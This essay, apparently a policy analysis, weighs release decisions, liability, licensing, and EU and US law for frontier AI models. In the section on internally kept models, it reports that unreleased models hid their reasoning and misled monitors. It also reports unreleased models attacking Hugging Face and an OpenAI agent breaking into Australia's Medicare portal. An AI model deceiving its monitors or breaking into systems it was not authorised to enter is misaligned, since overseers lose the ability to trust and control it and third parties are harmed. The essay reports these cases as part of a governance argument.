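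Selective access also has faults. The developer decides who counts as a defender, and it may overlook a small hospital or the volunteers who maintain a widely used program. The defenders it chooses can lose access without warning, as Anthropic's partners did in June. NTIA adds that defenders can use an open model on sensitive data without sending that data to another company. Some defenders will therefore be worse off while a developer withholds the weights, even if defenders as a whole gain from the delay.

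### Models that never leave the company

A developer can avoid most of these disputes by keeping its best model to itself. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, some of which hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading account of it. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, and "many" could still be a small share of the two companies' employees, but the concern fits OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

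OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. The evidence supports the point about internal models, although a company that earns its money from releases has an obvious reason to make it. Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face and, apparently, the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal.

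Withholding a model reduces misuse, but it does much less to prevent harm from a model that acts against instructions. In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that it used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company had no plans to release it and said it routinely trains exploratory models that it never intends to sell. Such a model can write code that the company depends on. If the company trains later models on its data, its faults may also pass to models that the public will use. Outsiders can't help find those faults unless the company gives evaluators access.

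Internal use also concentrates power more than a closed release does, because the company has an ability that no customer or competitor can pay to use. The public can still get some of the benefits. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and other mathematicians can use the result without having the model. Mills reports that some people favour a similar arrangement, with the strongest models kept inside the company and products for science, mathematics and business offered to outsiders. The company would then decide which problems its best model worked on, and for whom.

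If a model is too dangerous both to release and to use internally, the remaining choice is to stop using it or to delay training its successor until the company can control it. On 28 July, a group of 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for ways to make such delays possible. According to Willison, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the effort to be international because a company that waits alone may lose its lead. As with a delayed release, the wait would be most useful if researchers used it to learn how to keep the next model under control.

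## Who should answer for a release that turns out to be a mistake?

A developer can cause harm by releasing a model or by withholding it, so even a careful developer will sometimes choose wrongly. Rittel and Webber wrote that planners are liable for the consequences of their actions. But people harmed by a mistaken release may want the developer to accept blame, explain itself or pay them, and it can owe them one of these without owing the others.

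Blame and compensation don't always go together. A company that releases an untested model and gets lucky deserves blame but owes nobody compensation, while a quarry owner who breaks a neighbour's window despite taking every precaution should pay for the glass but doesn't deserve blame. The duty to explain applies in more cases than either. Rittel told his audience in Karlsruhe that if he let someone else plan for him, he would want to know how they reached their judgments, so that he kept some control over what he had delegated. He would want to know this whether or not the plan succeeded, and by the same reasoning a developer owes the public its reasons even for a release that goes well.

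### Which mistakes the law forgives

Rittel and Webber left open whether planners who follow the rules of their profession have a defence when they are wrong, as scientists do. In law, the answer depends on the kind of liability. Under negligence, developers have a right to be wrong, provided they took reasonable care. Suppose a model gives a patient dangerous advice because of a rare fault. If the developer ran the tests that a reasonable company would have run and they didn't reveal the fault, it doesn't have to compensate the patient.

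Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm however careful it was. Weil, a law professor, explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that American law applies this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can cause serious harm even when people take care. If a pet tiger bites off a neighbour's hand, its owner has to pay even if the cage was good. Weil thinks frontier AI belongs in much the same category.

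Strict liability for products is narrower, because the injured person usually has to show that the product was defective. A model isn't defective just because a fraudster used it to write a polite email, in the same way that a kitchen knife isn't defective because somebody used it in a robbery.

Some product laws also include a development-risk defence, which excuses a manufacturer that can prove nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The company's own ignorance is not enough, so a developer that skipped a well-known test can't use the defence. This is the closest the law comes to the scientist's immunity. It could matter a great deal for frontier models, because the failures people fear most are often ones nobody yet knows how to test for.

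### From irreversibility to full liability

Doker inferred that regulators have no right to be wrong because their errors could do irreversible harm. The better argument for that inference is about incentives. A company that can withdraw a faulty model may be able to limit the damage once it sees the fault. If nobody will be able to correct the mistake, the company needs a reason to be careful before the release, and expecting to pay for all the harm gives it one.

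The worst harms are too large for anyone to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation would not be feasible. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's own loss, in smaller cases where the company can still pay. The company would then pay for the expected cost of a catastrophe before one happens.

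For example, suppose a fault has a 1 in 10 chance of causing an accident that costs $10 million, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. On average, ordinary damages for the accident cost the company $1 million, while the catastrophe costs society $1 billion. To make the company face that cost too, a court would have to add $10 billion to the damages for the accident, because the accident happens only one time in ten. Preventing the fault would then be worth about $1 billion to the company.

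American courts could not do this now. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal, Weil notes that current law requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional, and in this example they are 1,000 times the compensation.

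The proposal also depends on small accidents happening first. Weil concedes that liability can deter a large incident only if smaller, more likely incidents are associated with it. If the first serious failure is the catastrophe, as Yudkowsky fears, there will have been no earlier lawsuit to deter it. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. Weil accepts this too, and would base the damages on how much preventing the small harm also reduces the risk of the large one. A court would then have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, which is as hard for a judge as for a developer deciding whether to wait.

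Liability has other limits where harm is permanent. Compensation can cover a bereaved family's rent, but it can't undo the death. If a modest disaster could bankrupt a company, the company has no further financial reason to avoid a worse one.

Heavy liability can also discourage companies from admitting mistakes. Australia learned from OpenAI that an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare portal. As the potential cost of such a report rises, a company's lawyers have more reason to advise silence and its employees have less reason to look for problems. Aviation has partly solved this problem. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally does not penalise people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. This protection excludes accidents and crimes, and injured passengers can still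 sue. A similar system for AI could protect people who report errors while still allowing those harmed by the errors to sue.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) partly addresses this. It proposes that developers report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days, that these reports be exempt from public-records laws, and that companies be barred from retaliating against whistleblowers. But its definition of a critical incident is narrow, covering only stolen or maliciously altered weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Based on the known facts, the Medicare break-in would probably not have counted.

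Irreversibility therefore gives society a good reason to influence the developer before the release. Liability and a requirement to get permission both take effect beforehand, so irreversibility alone doesn't show that liability is the best way to do it.

### When permission works better than payment

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

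A developer usually understands its model better than an official does, which is a reason to prefer liability to regulation, because liability lets the developer choose its own precautions. But a government may know more about how terrorists try to obtain pathogens. Liability is also usually cheaper to run, because courts have to act only when something goes wrong, whereas a regulator has to examine every case. That advantage matters less for frontier models, since only a few companies make them.

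The other two considerations favour requiring permission, at least for the worst cases. A pandemic could cost far more than any developer owns. If criminals use a downloaded model to attack a bank, its customers may never learn which model it was, let alone prove that the attack would have failed without it. A developer that expects to escape most lawsuits, or to go bankrupt in the largest, has too little to fear from liability.

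Irreversibility is not among the four. Courts routinely award damages for fatal car accidents, even though death is irreversible. Liability depends instead on whether the people making the decision face the threat of having to pay. If a hosted chatbot gives a patient bad advice, they probably do, because the patient knows which company to sue and the company can pay. If someone causes a catastrophe with public weights, they probably don't. In that case, irreversibility strengthens the case for requiring permission before release, because a regulator that steps in after publication can't recover the copies.

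Shavell concluded that society should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. But in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), he showed that regulators make mistakes because they know too little about the risk, while liability is too weak when companies can escape suit or can't pay in full. Using both is generally better than relying on either alone. For AI, this means that a licence should not protect a developer from lawsuits, because the official who approved the model may have missed the same fault as the company.

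Lawyers disagree about whether to rely mainly on liability or on regulation. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators have proper powers. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the core problem of frontier AI, which is that developers impose risks on other people. Weil also wants developers to carry more insurance if their models have more dangerous abilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). An insurer would probably want to see test results before selling a policy, so compulsory insurance could work rather like a private licence. But the largest disasters could bankrupt the insurer as well as the developer.

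### Amodei's proposal to block releases

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to take the power to stop releases, including Anthropic's own. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aeroplanes and called for regulation like the FAA's. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test each sufficiently large model for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only if it posed an unacceptable risk from those dangers, and there would be protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

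Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that his proposal went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in that plan could not block a release.

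The order that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came two days after Amodei's essay, and the government followed no procedure like the one he had described. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* criticised the lack of a settled approach. The episode could be used to argue for Amodei's proposal, because a proper law would have set limits, or to argue against giving officials more power. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, assumes that the government can already punish AI companies, and objects that this power has few clear limits and endangers protected expression.

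Anthropic's framework suggests several limits on the agency. The agency might have to sue instead of issuing orders itself, or it might be allowed to act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could appeal quickly.

The framework is less clear about timing. In its main example, the agency reviews documents that a developer publishes when it releases a model, and acts if the models "as deployed" are too dangerous. It could then fine the company, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict access to models already in use. This could work for a hosted model. It would be too late for public weights, because the agency could not locate every copy the way the FAA can locate the aeroplanes it grounds. The agency would therefore need to finish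 its review before the weights were published.

### Are weights speech?

Requiring a licence to publish model weights also raises a constitutional problem in the United States. The First Amendment protects free speech, and courts are most suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they speak. In the 1990s the government required licences to export encryption software. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled two to one that this requirement violated the rights of a mathematician who wanted to publish his source code, but the court withdrew the decision when it agreed to rehear the case. Opponents of licensing argue that model weights deserve similar protection.

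An article in Lawfare argues that model weights are not comparable to source code, because programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights only instruct a machine and nobody can read an argument in them. A later Lawfare article treats AI systems as tools for expression, which get some protection but less than speech does. On that view, a law forbidding models to criticise the government would still be unconstitutional. A third Lawfare article says lawmakers should specify which part of an AI system they are regulating, or courts may strike down their rules.

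Shavell's considerations most favour requiring permission before anyone publishes weights, because nobody can take that step back. The constitutional objection is also strongest in that case, because the licence would regulate publication itself, whereas a licence to host a model regulates a commercial service. Procedural safeguards may help. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that film censors could require approval in advance only if they acted quickly and had to justify a refusal promptly in court. One of Anthropic's options has similar safeguards, since the agency would have to sue and any emergency order would lapse unless a court upheld it. Such safeguards would not settle whether weights are speech, but they would give the licensing system a better chance of surviving if courts decide that weights are speech.

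### The law in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software as a product. According to the preamble, this is so whether people install the software or use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system is a manufacturer. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026.

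Under the directive, people but not companies can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. If a defective model helps criminals break into a hospital, the hospital can't claim for its costs, but a patient injured as a result might be able to claim. Developers can't avoid liability through their terms of service.

A claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This could be very hard with a frontier model, so the directive helps in two ways. If the developer fails to disclose required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.

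Rittel and Webber thought the consequences of a plan had no clear end, but legal claims need a time limit. Under the directive, people generally lose their right to compensation 10 years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

The development-risk defence remains, but countries can depart from it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering. A developer could therefore have to compensate a Finnish patient, but not a German one, for the same fault that nobody could have discovered.

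The defence may also be harder to use for a developer that hosts a model than for one that publishes its weights. A manufacturer has to show that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on the market or while it was still under the manufacturer's control. A host keeps control for as long as it runs the model, so it can't rely on what people knew at launch if researchers discovered the fault a year later. A developer that publishes weights might argue that it gave up control on the day of release. The argument could fail because the directive counts the ability to supply updates as control, and the developer can always publish a new version, though nobody has to install it. If courts accept the argument, developers will be liable for fewer mistakes when they can't undo a release than when they can.

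Free and open-source software is exempt only if someone develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. Supplying a product free of charge can still be commercial. A student who publishes a model as a hobby is probably exempt, while a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service probably isn't. It is less certain whether a file of weights is a product at all. The preamble excludes information, including "the mere source code of software", and a publisher could argue that weights without a program to run them are no different from source code.

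Models already on sale stay under the 1985 directive, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a later substantial modification or update may bring them under the new one. A directive needs national laws to carry it out, and many countries are late. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that, as of 4 December, Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament. Where a country has not passed such a law, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

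The EU had also planned an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, but the European Commission abandoned it in 2025. The AI Act applies to frontier models and imposes duties and fines, but it does not provide compensation for people who are harmed.

### The law in the United States

Americans mostly have to rely on their states' ordinary negligence and product liability law. The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The EU draws a similar line between software and information. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no final judgment on the company's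 liability.

States have been more willing to require disclosure from AI developers than to make them pay for harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and New York has passed a similar law called RAISE. In June, Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that the Illinois legislature had passed SB 315, which would be the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers' safety practices, and that the governor planned to sign it. Colorado, by contrast, scaled back its own AI law in May.

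CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events to June 2026, found the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and modest ones that resemble what companies already do became law. It also reports that the government wanted a federal framework to override the states' separate rules but did not yet have one. Anthropic's framework would allow a federal law to override state rules only if it were at least as strict as Anthropic's own proposals, and would preserve people's right to sue under state law.

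Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the harm. The law doesn't decide which of them should pay.

Strict liability may face constitutional limits. Minnesota has imposed it in a law against "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people. In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) thinks a federal appeals court's review of this law may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before it is liable. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them, because cautious booksellers would then sell only what they had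 read. A developer that had to pay for every harmful image might likewise block many harmless ones.

### Who is the planner when a stranger alters the model?

Rittel and Webber held planners responsible for the actions they generate. It is fairly clear who planned a freeway. Responsibility is less clear when a model's weights are public, because the company that trained the model, the stranger who stripped out its safeguards, the website that distributed the altered version and the criminal who used it could each blame the others.

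The AI Act does not settle who has to comply when someone fine-tunes a general-purpose model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes. The European Commission tried to settle this in guidelines. According to its *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. People who don't know how much computation the original took can use a fixed threshold instead. For the most capable models, that threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

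The threshold protects small businesses from paperwork, but it is based on how much computing a modification uses rather than how dangerous the result is. The House chairs reported that anyone could remove the safeguards from a leading Chinese model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, a tiny fraction of what it takes to train one. The person who makes a model more dangerous will therefore almost never become its provider.

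The Product Liability Directive deals better, in principle, with people who modify a model. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. They can escape liability by proving that the defect is in a part they did not change. But someone who posts an altered model anonymously and for free is hard to find, and may not count as supplying it commercially.

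The directive's definition of a substantial modification could also favour less careful developers. Where no product-safety rule sets a threshold, a change is substantial only if it increases or alters the danger and the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee it. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on the assumption that people would remove its refusals. A company that later did so commercially could argue that OpenAI had foreseen the change, so it was not substantial and OpenAI was still the only manufacturer. A developer that had never considered the possibility could more easily pass responsibility on. Courts may well avoid this reading, since it would punish developers for doing the right tests.

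California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have divided responsibility more clearly. It would have extended the original developer's duty of care to altered versions of its model, unless someone had spent at least $10 million on fine-tuning. This would have given the developer a strong reason to test what others could do with the model before publishing the weights. It would also have made the developer answer for the actions of people it didn't know and couldn't stop.

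It is partly fair to hold a developer responsible for what others do with a model it released. In negligence law, someone who made another person's crime possible can still be liable, particularly if the risk of such a crime was what made their conduct careless. A developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights can hardly claim it didn't expect anyone to remove the safeguards. But it should not have to answer for everything. If a company fine-tunes an open model for hospital paperwork, accidentally weakens its refusals and never checks, that company was in the best position to find the fault. Someone who knowingly prepares a version for criminals is the most to blame, even if they have no money and the victims have to seek compensation elsewhere.

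### Rittel's accomplices

If the original developer alone had to pay for the harm from a mistaken release, victims would at least know whom to sue. Rittel, by contrast, called every plan a venture, because nobody can anticipate all its consequences, and advised planners to find "accomplices" who would share the risk. Separately, he advised planners to actively involve the people a plan affects, because they often know most about its likely effects and because "nobody wants to be 'planned at'".

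The accomplices and the people affected may be different groups. A developer's investors and early customers choose to join the venture and hope to gain from it, but a patient whose hospital loses its computers to an attack made no such choice. Sharing the risk with partners should therefore change how the developer and its partners divide the compensation they owe, not how much the patient receives. The Product Liability Directive follows this principle. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can generally claim the full amount from any of them, and that company can then pursue the others.

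The American nuclear industry shares risk on a larger scale. Each reactor operator must buy insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a common fund, up to a limit. This gives every operator a reason to care about the others' safety. Frontier developers could set up a similar fund, and the directive already allows EU countries to create compensation schemes for people who can't collect from an insolvent manufacturer. But a reckless developer would pay only part of the cost of its own mistake, so contributions would have to rise with the danger of each company's models. Victims or taxpayers would still bear any loss above the limit.

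Rittel had open argument in mind as well as money. He wanted planners to set out the case for and against each choice in public, because he thought that only doubt could test a plan. Anthropic's framework would require something like this between experts. An independent evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report and publish any disagreement with its main claims. Rittel would also have asked hospital managers, teachers and the volunteers who maintain widely used software. These people may foresee problems that no evaluator would think to test for.

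A developer can't consult everyone its model will affect, and it can't publish details that would help an attacker. Rittel also didn't expect argument to produce agreement. But a company that published its reasons for a release and answered a serious objection with evidence deserves less blame for a mistake than one that kept the objection to itself. People injured by the mistake need the same compensation from either company.
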